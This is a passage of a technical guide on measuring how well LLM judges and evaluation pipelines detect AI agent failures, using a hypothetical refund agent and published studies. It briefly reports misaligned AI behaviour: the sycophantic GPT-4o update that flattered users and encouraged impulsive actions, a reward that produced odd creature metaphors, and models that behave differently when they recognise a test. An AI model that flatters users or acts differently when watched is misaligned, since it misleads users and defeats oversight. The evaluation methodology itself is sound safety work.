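Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare these methods in theory, in simulations and on human votes between chatbots. With about 10% of the votes used as calibration data, the 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 percentage points wide for PPI++ and 76 to 96 for Rogan-Gladen. Maximum likelihood and a method based on efficient influence functions performed about as well as PPI++.

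Their formulas also show what the refund company could gain. Suppose it runs the judge on the same 1,000 conversations and has people label another 200 chosen at random, and that the judge's error rates and the failure rate are as estimated above.

| Method | Approximate 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | ±4.3 |
| PPI | ±3.3 |
| The 200 human labels alone | ±2.6 |
| PPI++ | ±2.2 |

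Labelling 200 random conversations and ignoring the judge would therefore give a more precise estimate than the Rogan-Gladen correction. The margins of error are rough because a random sample of 200 would contain only about seven failures. Even PPI++ would not show whether the agent is within the 2% tolerance.

Similarly, Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on chatbot comparisons and found that none was accurate enough for its corrected results to beat human labels alone, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. By their formula, when the failure rate is 3.7%, a judge needs a sensitivity and specificity of about 97% each to beat human labels alone.

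With Rogan-Gladen, a company can reuse its calibration results, whereas PPI++ generally needs new labels for every version of the agent. Fiedler notes that much of this saving disappears in practice, because the company still has to label some of the new version's outputs to check whether the old error rates apply. PPI++ is the better choice when the company can afford to label a random sample of each release's outputs. Rogan-Gladen is more useful for a quick estimate between releases, or when the only available calibration set contains more failures than a random sample would.

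Several newer methods are meant to make better use of a small number of labels. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) restrict the judge's error rates to a plausible range before estimating the failure rate. This reduced the average squared error by up to about 9%, or by about 30% when they also grouped outputs by the judge's confidence. They also find that when failures are rare, a wrong assumption about the false-positive rate harms the estimate more than one about sensitivity, as in the refund example.

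*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) gives a method for calculating in advance how many human reviews a study needs. The method in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) lets a team check its results repeatedly while labelling continues. Its validity depends on choosing the items for human review at random, so it remained valid in tests with biased judges and with judges that shared most of their errors. The only effect of a poor judge is that the team has to label more items.

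### Choosing the threshold for a flag

Many LLM judges can give a score instead of a yes or no, and the evaluator then chooses a threshold score for flagging an output. A lower threshold catches more failures and raises more false alarms. The best threshold depends on how much worse a missed failure is than a false alarm.

Let *r* be the chance that a particular output is a real failure, *C*ₘ the cost of missing a failure and *C*ₐ the cost of a false alarm. Flagging the output avoids an expected cost of *r* × *C*ₘ and adds one of (1 − *r*) × *C*ₐ, so it is worthwhile when

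*r* > *C*ₐ / (*C*ₐ + *C*ₘ).

If a missed failure is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the evaluator should flag anything with more than a 9% chance of being a failure. If it is 50 times as bad, the threshold falls to about 2%.

A judge's score of 9% may not correspond to a 9% chance of failure, so comparing possible thresholds on labelled data is safer. The table below compares the refund agent's current threshold with two invented ones. It applies each threshold's error rates to 1,000 conversations, 37 of which are failures, and gives each false alarm a weight of 1.

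| Threshold | Faulty items flagged, of 50 | Clean items flagged, of 150 | Failures missed | False alarms | Cost if a miss counts as 10 | Cost if a miss counts as 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 30 | 2 | 15 | 13 | 163 | 763 |
| Current | 40 | 6 | 7 | 38 | 108 | 388 |
| Low | 46 | 18 | 3 | 116 | 146 | 266 |

The current threshold is best if a missed failure is between about 3 and 20 times as bad as a false alarm. If the ratio is higher, the company should use the low threshold. A false alarm mostly takes up staff time, while an undetected false refund message may cost a customer money, so the company should consider the severity scale when setting the ratio.

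Collot and colleagues advise choosing the threshold with the highest *J*, which here is the low one. *J* gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight, but 1,000 conversations contain 37 failures and 963 clean ones, so using *J* means treating a missed failure as 963/37, or about 26, times as bad as a false alarm. The company should decide whether it agrees with that ratio before using *J* to choose a threshold.

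They also recommend tuning the threshold on labelled data that the evaluator doesn't use to report the judge's accuracy. Otherwise the evaluator may pick a threshold that happens to suit those items, and the reported error rates will be too low.

The best threshold for finding failures may be a poor one for estimating how common they are. With the same calibration set and 1,000 test conversations, the margin on the Rogan-Gladen estimate would be ±3.7 points at the high threshold and ±6.9 at the low one. The company can save the judge's scores, then use the low threshold to select conversations for staff to review and the high one to estimate the failure rate. The record then needs to include the sensitivity and specificity at each threshold.

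## How weak instrumentation hides faults

A company can measure its oracle's sensitivity carefully and still miss most failures, because the calibration set contains only failures that somebody captured and showed to the oracle. Many failures never reach the oracle, and some are lost after it flags them.

### The detection chain

A failure has to pass five links before it can affect a release decision:

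1. Trigger: the test creates the conditions in which the failure happens.
2. Capture: the instrumentation stores the evidence of it.
3. Recognition: the oracle identifies the evidence as a failure.
4. Label: the scoring form has a category for it.
5. Decision: the result reaches the person or program that approves the release.

Suppose the refund agent's tests create the conditions for 60% of the false refund messages that customers would receive. The instrumentation captures 90% of those, and the judge recognises 80% of the captured ones. The form accepts a refund fault only in conversations tagged as refund requests, which covers half of the failures the judge recognises. Everything on the form reaches the decision. With these invented rates, the share of failures that counts in the end is

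0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.216, or about 22%.

Each rate is a share of the failures that reached that link, so the rates multiply even if the links are not independent.

A calibration set normally measures only the judge's sensitivity, so the company could truthfully report a sensitivity of 80% for its judge even though the whole evaluation detects about a fifth of the failures. The Rogan-Gladen correction has the same limit, because it adjusts for the judge's errors but not for losses at the other links. Failures that never occur during the test are not strictly false negatives, but customers will still encounter them.

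### Finding the weakest link

The company can look for the weakest link by tracing failures it already knows about. For example, it could collect 100 false refund messages from customer complaints, confirm each one against the ledger, and work out how far each would have got in the evaluation. With the rates above, the results would be:

| Link | Share that passes | Failures left, of 100 | Share detected if only this link were perfect |
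|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 60% | 60 | 36% |
| Capture | 90% | 54 | 24% |
| Recognition | 80% | 43 | 27% |
| Label | 50% | 22 | 43% |
| Decision | 100% | 22 | 22% |

The trigger link loses the most failures, 40 of 100, but the label link is the weakest because it loses the largest share of the failures that reach it. Adding a category to the form would double the detection rate and probably take very little work. A perfect judge would raise the rate only to 27%.

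The last column assumes that the rescued failures would do as well at the later links as the others did, which may be optimistic. Complaints are also a biased sample, because a customer who believes the false message may never complain. Planted faults can help cover the failures that customers don't report.

If any link passes nothing, improving the others has no effect.

### A release gate that ignored the judge

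Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) describe an evaluation with a link of this kind in *Catching One in Five*. They studied a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders and is made by their employer, Lumivate. The tests simulated customers of a Singapore coffee brand, who wrote in English or Mandarin and usually sent five to nine messages.

An LLM judge gave each conversation a pass or fail for intent, brand voice and personalisation, and could add a note about a suspected bug. A separate release gate could block a release. In one set of 100 conversations, the gate flagged none, but human reviewers who checked the same conversations and their tool calls confirmed 23 distinct defects. Even allowing for chance, catching 0 of 23 implies that the gate catches at most about 14% of such defects.

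The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, did not reply, or broke a fixed rule that code could check. It never read the judge's scores. In an earlier set of 381 conversations, the gate failed 121, all because the agent did not reply.

Zhang and colleagues then examined the judge's output for 220 conversations. The judge had added a bug note to 125 of them, and a keyword search classed 114 of the notes as describing problems with order confirmation or cart contents. The judge had filed 113 of those 114 under "brand voice". Its rubric had no category for keeping track of the order, respecting safeguards, recovering from interruptions or safety, although half of the 30 recurring problems that reviewers confirmed during the study were of these kinds. None of the 125 notes led the gate to fail a conversation.

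Both the label link and the decision link were broken, so repairing only one would have achieved little. New categories would have made no difference while the gate did not use the scores. If the company had connected the gate to the old categories, staff would have received a report about the agent's tone when the real problem was a wrong order.

How much of the conversation the judge considered also affected which faults it caught. In one test, a customer asked for the total for a flat white, asked two questions about how strong it was, and then wrote "ok cool, just confirm my order". A judge that looks mainly at the last reply can't tell whether the agent confirmed the right order at the right price. Zhang and colleagues report that the judge was better at catching faults visible in a single reply, such as an invented statistic or the wrong language. They describe this difference in words,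 from "medium" to almost none, and give no measured rate for each type of fault.

They conclude that the judge usually detected the defects and that the system around it lost the information. The evidence for the loss is stronger than the evidence for detection, because nobody checked how many of the judge's 125 notes were correct. The judge wrote a note on 57% of the conversations. Two people independently labelled 80 of the test conversations and found defects in 15 and 9 of them, or 16 (20%) combined. If the two sets of conversations are comparable, at most about a third of the notes concerned a conversation in which either person saw a defect. The annotators missed some defects too, but a gate that failed every conversation with a note would probably raise many false alarms.

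The study has other limits. It covers one agent and one brand, the 23 defects come from one analyst's review, and the simulated customers placed harder orders than real ones would. The title refers to a less extreme estimate, based partly on a set in which the evaluation caught 2 of 9 recurring problems. Judging by their numbers, the conversations in that set are among the 100 in which the gate flagged nothing, so the two catches probably came from the judge's scores.

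The company could not have corrected the gate's figures afterwards with the Rogan-Gladen formula, because the formula divides by *J*, which is zero for a gate that never responds to quality problems.

The recorded verdict can also contradict the judge's own findings. *AJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for judges that can use tools, describes an agent that had to find a mathematics paper and rename the file `answer.html`. The agent read 51 files and renamed none. The judge searched for `answer.html`, confirmed that it did not exist, and wrote that the agent had not created it, but the recorded verdict was a pass. The judge may have run out of tokens before it gave a final verdict, or the software may have read an earlier part of its output. A person can find such errors quickly by comparing some of the judge's explanations with the recorded verdicts.

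### Why judges miss omissions

An oracle may detect one kind of failure well and another hardly at all. Fox and colleagues compared how well a judge detects missing facts in medical notes with how well it detects added or altered ones. They took notes they had checked against consultation transcripts and made one change to each, removing a fact in 293 cases and adding or altering one in 202. They then measured how often the judge scored the changed note below the original, counting a tie as half, so 0.5 is chance.

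The eight tested versions of the judge differed in whether the instructions mentioned completeness, whether the judge gave a verdict or a score, and whether it answered once or eight times. Results ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts, and from 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

Outside an experiment, the judge has no perfect original to compare a note with. When the judges graded single notes, the best version that gave scores flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of complete notes, a difference that could be due to chance. One of the yes/no versions flagged 42.3% of notes with an omission, but also 32.1% of complete ones. Neither rewording the instructions nor searching automatically for a better prompt produced a usable detector.

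Two of the designs also ran on a Gemini judge, which scored above 0.95 on added or altered facts but 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions. One version of this judge could detect about 20% of omissions in single notes with few false alarms, so how badly a judge does on single notes depends on the model.

Fox and colleagues' explanation is that a judge can examine the words of a false statement, but an omission leaves no words in the note to examine. They therefore replaced the open question "is anything missing?" with a series of closed ones. A model first lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. The judge then decides whether the note contains each fact, and the system flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

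| Method | Omissions detected | Critical omissions detected | Complete notes wrongly flagged | Cost per note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate steps, with a verdict on each fact | 24.6% | 39.7% | 2.7% | $0.45 |
| One prompt that asks for both steps, with more room to reason | 36.9% | 58.9% | 6.2% | $0.046 |

Both methods are better than the original judges, but even the better detector missed more than 60% of the notes with an omission. The cheaper method gives only a score, while the other identifies the missing fact, so a person can check the flag more easily.

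The separate verdicts seem to matter more than the list. On a smaller set of notes, an ordinary judge scored 0.57 on omissions. Adding the list to its prompt raised the score to 0.63, and giving it more room to reason, without the list, raised it to 0.67. Giving a verdict on each fact raised it to 0.79.

Fact-by-fact checking is worse at finding added or altered content, because an invented statement doesn't make any expected fact disappear. An evaluator who uses it still needs a second check for false statements. Fact-by-fact checking also fails when the note repeats the removed fact elsewhere, as 57 notes did, usually under another heading. The separate-steps method flagged none of them, and the single prompt flagged four.

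The detection rates changed on 261 notes from commercial products. With its original threshold, the single prompt flagged 85.1% of the notes with a known omission, but also 44.2% of those an earlier audit had cleared. A stricter threshold lowered these rates to 32.2% and 5.2%. A team that adopts the method therefore has to calibrate it on its own outputs.

All four authors have a commercial interest in the result, because they build evaluation tools at Composo and designed the separate-steps method themselves. They released the prompts and most of the judgements, so others can check the work. They also cite an earlier study in which physicians found omissions about as often as other errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. That study used a different task, but it suggests that the weakness may be specific to LLM judges.

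Suppose the refund company also requires its agent to tell customers when a refund fails. Failing to tell them is a separate fault, and a judge asked the general question "did the agent leave anything out?" will probably miss many instances. The company should instead list what the customer needs to know, such as the failed request, the next step and the deadline, and have the judge check each item.

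### Situations and evidence that the evaluation lacks

Saved transcripts take little effort to grade, but they may never contain the situation in which the fault appears. *Online Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) finds that methods based on recorded sessions perform worse mainly for this reason, not because their reasoning is weaker. Its own method creates the situation, for instance by making a household request and observing what the agent does. An agent may agree to the request and do something else, so the evidence has to include both the promise and the later action. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test, so a fault may appear only in real use.

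When the situation does occur, the log may omit the evidence. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), an overview of judges that gather their own evidence, notes that a judge reading only the supplied text cannot see database records, files or the state of a screen. *trajectory-judge* (2026) tested the effect by planting faults in the steps of a simulated support agent without changing its final reply. A judge that read only the request and the reply flagged faulty runs no more often than clean ones. Another judge, told to check each step, flagged all of these faults and none of 100 clean runs. The result comes from one simulated help desk and two locally run models, and none of the judges could reliably verify the reply itself.

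A plausible answer can also hide missing evidence. In a case study in *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026), two LLM judges gave such an answer scores of 0.85 or higher, although the log showed that the agent had never retrieved the document the answer depended on.

Incomplete evidence can be worse than none if the judge treats it as complete. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked judges whether an answer cited an internet standard that a newer one had replaced. The judges saw the titles, dates and summaries of both documents. In some tests they also saw a line from a record of replacements, after the researchers had deleted half its entries. The table shows how many of the 24 affected errors each judge caught.

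| Judge | Documents only | With the record, "in force" | With the record, "no replacement recorded" | With "in force" and a warning that the record is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Every judge caught fewer errors with the record than without it, and most of the missed answers passed without comment. The wording "no replacement recorded" was true but didn't help the judges catch the errors they had missed. A warning helped three judges, but it also brought back false alarms. With the record alone, GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged none of 48 older standards that were still in force. With the warning, it flagged eight, the same number as without the record. The judges therefore seem to have responded to the warning more by ignoring the record than by checking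 it against the documents.

Part of the problem for Gemini was a missing label. When Shah and colleagues added a category for a conflict between the record and the documents, Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 errors, while the other judges rarely or never used it. The experiment covers one type of error in one collection of standards, but it is a reason to mark gaps explicitly. If the refund company gives its judge a list of failed refund requests, a request absent from the list should not look like one that succeeded.

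The point at which an evaluation captures messages can also hide a fault. The refund record captures messages after any output filter, because those are the messages customers read. If the filter blocks most false refund messages, the evaluation won't show how often the model writes them. The failure rate could then jump when someone changes the filter or uses the same model in another product. Capturing messages both before and after the filter exposes these faults, and evaluators can plant faults to measure how much the filter hides.

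*What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) notes that limits on steps or tokens can also cut transcripts short, which changes the denominator of a reported failure rate. Suppose 20 of 100 test conversations stop before the agent mentions a refund, and 4 of the other 80 contain a false refund message. Counting the 20 as passes gives a failure rate of 4%, but the rate among the 80 conversations that tested the fault is 5%.

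Timeouts need their own rule. When a run times out on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the grader checks whatever the agent has done so far. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports that 11.8% of these runs pass. Passing a timed-out run can be reasonable when the grader requires proof that the agent finished the task. But a fault test usually passes unless it finds a failure, so a conversation that stops early would pass by default.

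Removing interrupted runs can also hide a fault. *Benchmarks as Software* excludes about 27% of the original runs from one analysis because of infrastructure failures such as crashes and login errors. Excluding them is sensible for comparing models, but a payment timeout is one of the conditions that trigger the refund fault. If the company discards every conversation with a timeout, it will remove the cases most likely to contain the failure.

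### Failures that disappear in an average

Averages can hide a failure even when an oracle has detected it. Fox and colleagues' separate-steps method checked about 38 facts per note, so one missing fact barely changed the overall score. Complete notes contained 95.3% of the expected facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%. On the smaller set, flagging notes with a low average detected 7.6% of omissions. Flagging any note that lacked a critical fact detected 20.6%, using the same verdicts and at the same false-alarm rate.

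The same thing happens when a fault affects mainly one group of users. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to use goblins and other creatures in their metaphors. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced only 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

User complaints after the release of GPT-5.1, not a falling evaluation score, prompted the first investigation of the habit. OpenAI later traced it to a training reward that favoured creature metaphors in the Nerdy personality. A goblin in a metaphor is usually harmless, but a false refund message that appears in only one language or for one payment method would be just as hard to see in an overall rate. The company should therefore report failure rates by user settings as well as by trigger condition.

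### Faults that developers found after release

Several developers have published accounts of faults that their evaluations missed. These accounts help show how links break, but not how often, because they cover only faults that somebody noticed and the developer chose to describe.

The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the evaluations before release generally looked good and that users in a small trial seemed to like the model. No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. The trial was a poor substitute for such an evaluation because people can prefer answers that agree with them, so sycophancy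 may have improved the trial's results.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because the trial results were favourable, and later called this the wrong decision. Similarly, OpenAI used its evaluations of hallucination and deception mostly to follow progress, not to block a release. It has since committed to treating such problems as reasons to stop a launch. It is less clear how much weight a vague doubt deserves, because testers may have similar doubts about many updates that turn out to be harmless.

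Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes bugs in the systems that run its Claude models. One bug began sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers on 5 August. It affected 0.8% of that model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, after users had complained for weeks.

At a rate of 0.8%, a test of 1,000 requests would include only about eight affected ones. Anthropic says its evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a check of the end result would not reveal them. The bug also affected users unevenly, because once the system had sent a user's request to the wrong server, it was likely to send the next ones there too. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during the affected period had at least one misrouted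 message.

Privacy controls made diagnosis harder by limiting which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic said it would build more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on the systems that serve customers, where they would catch faults that a separate test system doesn't have.

In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* described three more faults. One appeared only after a user had left a session idle for more than an hour. The software was then supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, but it did so on every later turn, which made the model forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. An evaluation that runs each task without a break would never trigger this fault. An unrelated change to the display also suppressed it in most command-line sessions, so engineers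 missed it even when they tested the public version.

Another fault came from an instruction that told the model to keep its replies short. Several weeks of testing had shown no decline in quality. When Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, one showed a 3% drop for two models. The company removed the instruction and now plans to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to such instructions. A small test can easily miss a drop of that size. An evaluator would need about 2,900 independent tasks for each version to detect a fall in the success rate from 80% to 77% with 80% power.

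## Planting known faults, and what a clean result is worth

Developers could describe those faults because somebody eventually noticed them. A fault that nobody notices leaves no complaint or flag, so an evaluator can't tell from ordinary results what share of failures the evaluation misses. If the refund company's evaluation finds eight real failures, the total could be ten or forty.

Planting faults supplies the missing total number of failures, because the company knows how many it created. Suppose it lets the agent issue 20 refunds in a copy of the payment system, and deletes each one from the ledger just before the agent's message confirming it reaches the customer. All 20 messages are false. If the evaluation flags 16 of them, it has missed 20% of the planted failures (these numbers are invented).

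Planted failures test every link of the detection chain from capture to decision, whereas a calibration set normally tests only recognition. They don't test the earlier trigger link, because the company creates the failures itself instead of waiting for the test conversations to provoke them.

### Mutation testing

Programmers have checked their tests this way since the 1970s. In mutation testing, a tool makes small changes to a working program, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to", and runs the tests on each altered copy, or mutant. A test that fails "kills" the mutant, and the share of mutants killed is the mutation score. A surviving mutant points to something the tests don't check, unless the change doesn't affect what the program does. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (Kiele, Saad and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that 5–20% of mutants behave exactly like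 the original program, and no general method can identify them all.

Their own experiment shows how much the choice of mutants matters. They asked five language models to write faulty versions of short Python programs, and used a much larger set of hidden tests to confirm which faults were real. On one benchmark, 12.2% of the mutants were real faults that passed the ordinary tests. When the models could read those tests and were told to evade them, the figure was 87.7%. Faults written to evade a check are good for finding its gaps, but they would make its miss rate look far too high, so an evaluator needs a separate set of faults to measure that rate.

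The same method works on LLM judges. In *Breaking Models to Test the Judge*, Delcourt, Ben Chaaben and colleagues (2026) planted 547 defects in class diagrams, which show the concepts in a software system and how they relate. Across six combinations of model and prompt, the judges found 82.4% of the defects. They found 97.8% of attributes taken from an unrelated subject but only 62.3% of missing attributes, and the three kinds of defect they found least often were all omissions. The overall score depends on how many easy defects the evaluator plants, so a record should give the result for each kind of defect.

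### Finding the smallest detectable fault

Gaikwad (2026), in *Benchmarking Methodology for Output Behavior Fault Detection*, sets out a full procedure for planting faults in systems that monitor live services. It is the methods document that Gaikwad's terminology draft described as still to come. With small changes, an evaluator can follow the same steps before release:

1. Freeze the detector's settings, including the judge's version, and declare what will count as a detection. Changing either one starts a new series of trials.
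2. Run the system without a fault, and record the mean and standard deviation of the rate that the fault will change.
3. Plant one fault of known size, confirm that its actual size is within 10% of the intended size, and note whether the detector raises the declared signal.
4. Remove the fault and wait for the detector to return to normal, since alerting software often suppresses repeated alerts.
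5. Run at least 20 trials for each kind and size of fault.
6. Report coverage, the share of trials with a detection, together with the size of the fault.
7. Search for the smallest fault that reaches a chosen coverage.
8. Run the system with no fault for at least as long as all the faulty trials took, and count the false alarms.
9. Compare the size of the fault before and after any filter.

Suppose each of the refund company's trials has 200 conversations, and the evaluation raises an alarm if it flags at least ten of them. The company plants faults by deleting refunds from the ledger in a chosen share of conversations. The table gives invented results under most of the headings that Gaikwad requires. The omitted headings, such as time to detection and the difference between computer clocks, matter mainly for live monitoring.

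| What to report | Result |
|---|---|
| Observation point | The message as the customer receives it, and the ledger at that moment |
| Where the fault enters | The ledger, before the observation point |
| Detector settings | Judge version and instructions; alarm at ten flags in 200 conversations |
| Kind of fault | False refund messages, at full size from the first conversation |
| Baseline | 2% of conversations flagged, with a standard deviation of one point |
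| Caching | Off, so that the agent can't reuse an earlier reply |
| Coverage | 4 of 20 trials when the failure rate rises by 2 points; 15 of 20 at 5 points; 19 of 20 at 7.5 points; 20 of 20 at 10 points |
| Smallest detectable fault | 7.5 points, for a target coverage of 90% |
| False alarms | 1 in 80 runs without a fault |
| Effect of filtering | Not applicable, because this test system has no filter |

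To find the smallest detectable fault, the company started with one size that missed the 90% target (5 points) and one that reached it (10 points), then tried the midpoint. Because 7.5 points reached the target, it became the new upper limit. The search ends when the gap between the limits is smaller than a resolution set in advance, here three points.

The result would be a problem for a company with a tolerance of 2%, because its alarm would often miss a rise of five points. The result is also imprecise, because a fault with a true detection rate of 80% has about a 21% chance of being detected in at least 18 of 20 trials, which would meet the 90% target.

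Suppose the company later adds an output filter. A planted fault raises the rate of false messages by 10 points before the filter and by 2 points after it, so the filter hides 80% of the fault's effect. An evaluation that measures only the filtered messages must now detect a 2-point increase, and it detected a fault of that size in only 4 of 20 trials.

Both drafts are works in progress by one independent author. The IETF has not endorsed them, they expire in February 2027, and neither reports any results from using the procedure. Gaikwad sets no pass mark and forbids comparing results from different systems or settings. The trials must exclude real customers, who would otherwise receive the planted failures.

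### Counting only the flags that the fault caused

A judge can flag a run that contains a planted fault without having noticed the fault. In *trajectory-judge*, for four kinds of planted fault, the judge that saw only the request and the final reply flagged 34% to 76% of the faulty runs, but it flagged the same runs just as often without the faults. A smaller judge flagged 99% of all planted faults, but it also flagged every clean run.

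The remedy is to run the evaluation on each faulty copy and on its original, and subtract:

Δ = share of faulty copies flagged − share of originals flagged.

Both of those judges have a Δ of 0 or slightly below on the four kinds of fault, whereas a perfect judge would have a Δ of 1.

Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, used this measure on agents that work with simulated medical records. For one of the eight kinds of planted fault, which closely resembles the refund fault, Ghafouri deleted the step in which the agent placed an order but left the final answer reporting it as placed. Six judges flagged 80% of these cases on average when they could read the whole run, and a fixed set of rules caught all of them. When the judges could read only the final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs, and Δ was about zero for every kind of fault that left the answer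 unchanged.

Ghafouri also made 60 harmless edits, such as changing the order of the fields in a request. These controls are worth copying because a judge might otherwise react to signs of editing instead of the fault.

A flag should count only if it identifies the planted fault. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026) tested whether Gemini 3.0 Pro could find 180 errors planted in 60 academic papers. Some of the planted errors were absurd phrases, and the model also reported similar phrases that appeared in none of the papers, including a "telepathic squirrel". Delcourt and colleagues found a milder version of this problem. One judge detected 86.6% of the planted defects, but reviewers accepted only 35.5% of the issues it reported in unaltered diagrams. A judge that lists many possible problems is more likely to name the planted one by luck.

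### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

Even a careful paired test measures only how well the evaluation detects the faults somebody planted. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, compared planted and natural errors. They studied software that answers questions from a database and withholds any answer it rates as unreliable. They planted eight kinds of error in correct answers, 60 of each kind. The software withheld 70% to 100% of these, but only 43.7% of the wrong answers the model had produced by itself.

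The gap is even wider after allowing for false alarms. The software had already withheld 33% to 42% of the answers before Venkat and Anjali altered them, so planting an error raised the rate by 37 to 65 percentage points. Among the unaltered answers, it withheld 35.7% of the correct ones and only eight points more of the wrong ones. The eight-point difference is approximate, because a language model decided which answers were correct and about 9% of its verdicts changed when Venkat and Anjali rebuilt the labelling software and ran it again, but it is still far below 37.

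*trajectory-judge* provides similar evidence on a smaller scale. A judge caught 44 of 50 planted cases in which a support agent stopped too early, but only 6 of 13 natural ones. In the seven natural cases it missed, the agent had looked up the order and then written a reply that sounded like a resolution, a pattern that appeared in none of the planted cases.

Planted faults can look realistic and still differ from real ones. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), annotators mistook 83.7% of model-written programs for students' work and rated the model's bugs as more plausible than real ones. The model mostly made tidy, single mistakes, about two-thirds of them in conditions and boundaries. The students' errors were more varied, and 28.3% of their programs fitted none of the study's main categories.

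Planted errors can match natural ones closely when the task is narrow. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) compared the two kinds of error in multiplication. For each of 100 natural mistakes, the researchers generated 10,000 artificial ones at the same step, and nearly all the natural mistakes appeared among them. Conversations can go wrong in far more ways, so planted errors are unlikely to match natural ones as closely there.

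For an agent like the refund company's, the miss rate on planted faults probably understates the miss rate on real ones. Deleting a refund from the ledger leaves the agent's original message in place, and that message is probably clear and confident because the refund had succeeded. After a real timeout, the agent might write something vaguer that is harder for the judge to classify.

The company could instead make the payment software time out and let the agent write its own reply. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of hallucination detection, calls test data "semi-natural" when researchers arrange the conditions but the model makes the error. But the company can't choose how many failures it gets this way, and people have to read the replies to find them.

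It can also compare the planted faults with failures it has already confirmed. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) describes a similar check in software testing, of whether the tests that reveal real bugs also kill the mutants. If the judge flags 90% of planted messages but only half of the false messages from customer complaints, the lower figure is safer to use.

### When the planted fault is defective

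A planted fault may not be a fault. In Ballı's study, none of the Turkish "wrong" answers that the length limit cut short was usable as a wrong answer. About 81% of them began with a cut-off pleasantry such as "Of course", and 12.2% repeated the correct answer, so no judge could have told those apart from the correct answer.

Some defects are easy to find by machine. Ballı built a second set of 50 sentences, each of which was supposed to have a number changed, and planted defects by leaving 20 of them unchanged. A simple comparison of each sentence with its original found all 20 and raised no false alarms. The refund company can run a similar check by querying the ledger after each deletion.

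When a language model writes the faults, somebody has to read them. Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 for each combination of model, language and prompt, based on the formula

*n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *d*),

where *d* is the share of defective items and *C* is the chance of seeing at least one. If 30% are defective, reading 13 gives a 99% chance of noticing. If 10% are defective, it takes 44.

Subtler defects in the planted faults can make the miss rate too high or too low. Delcourt and colleagues inspected 79 difficult mutants and found that ten had barely harmed the diagram, so a judge that ignored them may have been right. *trajectory-judge* had the opposite problem. In 75 of its faulty runs, the agent refunded one amount and named another in its reply. A real agent running the same tasks always named the amount it had refunded, so the mismatch gave judges a clue they would not normally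 have.

### What zero failures can show

Suppose the refund company runs 300 independent test conversations and finds no false refund message. If the true failure rate is *p* and the oracle never misses a failure, the chance of this clean result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. A high failure rate would make the result very unlikely. The usual upper limit, at 95% confidence, is the rate at which the chance of a clean result falls to 5%. For *n* conversations,

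(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0, and for small rates ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

This is known as the rule of three. With 300 conversations, the failure rate could be as high as about 1%.

A real oracle misses some failures. If its sensitivity is *Se*, the chance that a conversation contains a failure and the oracle flags it is *p* × *Se*, which takes the place of *p* in the calculation. The limit becomes

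*p* ≈ 3 / (*n* × *Se*).

| Sensitivity | Upper limit after 0 failures in 300 conversations | Clean conversations needed for a limit of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 300 |
| 80% | 1.25% | 375 |
| 50% | 2% | 600 |
| 20% | 5% | 1,500 |
| Not measured | None | Cannot be calculated |

With a tolerance of 2%, the company can therefore pass the agent on this evidence only if the oracle catches at least half of the failures. The hypothetical detection chain described earlier caught about 22%, so a clean result from it would be compatible with a failure rate of almost 5%.

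The sensitivity is an estimate. If a judge flagged 40 of 50 known failures (80%), its true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 67%, which would raise the limit from 1.25% to 1.5%. The choice between planted and natural faults can change the limit more. In *trajectory-judge*, the judge caught 88% of planted early stops and 46% of natural ones, which would give limits of 1.1% and 2.2%.

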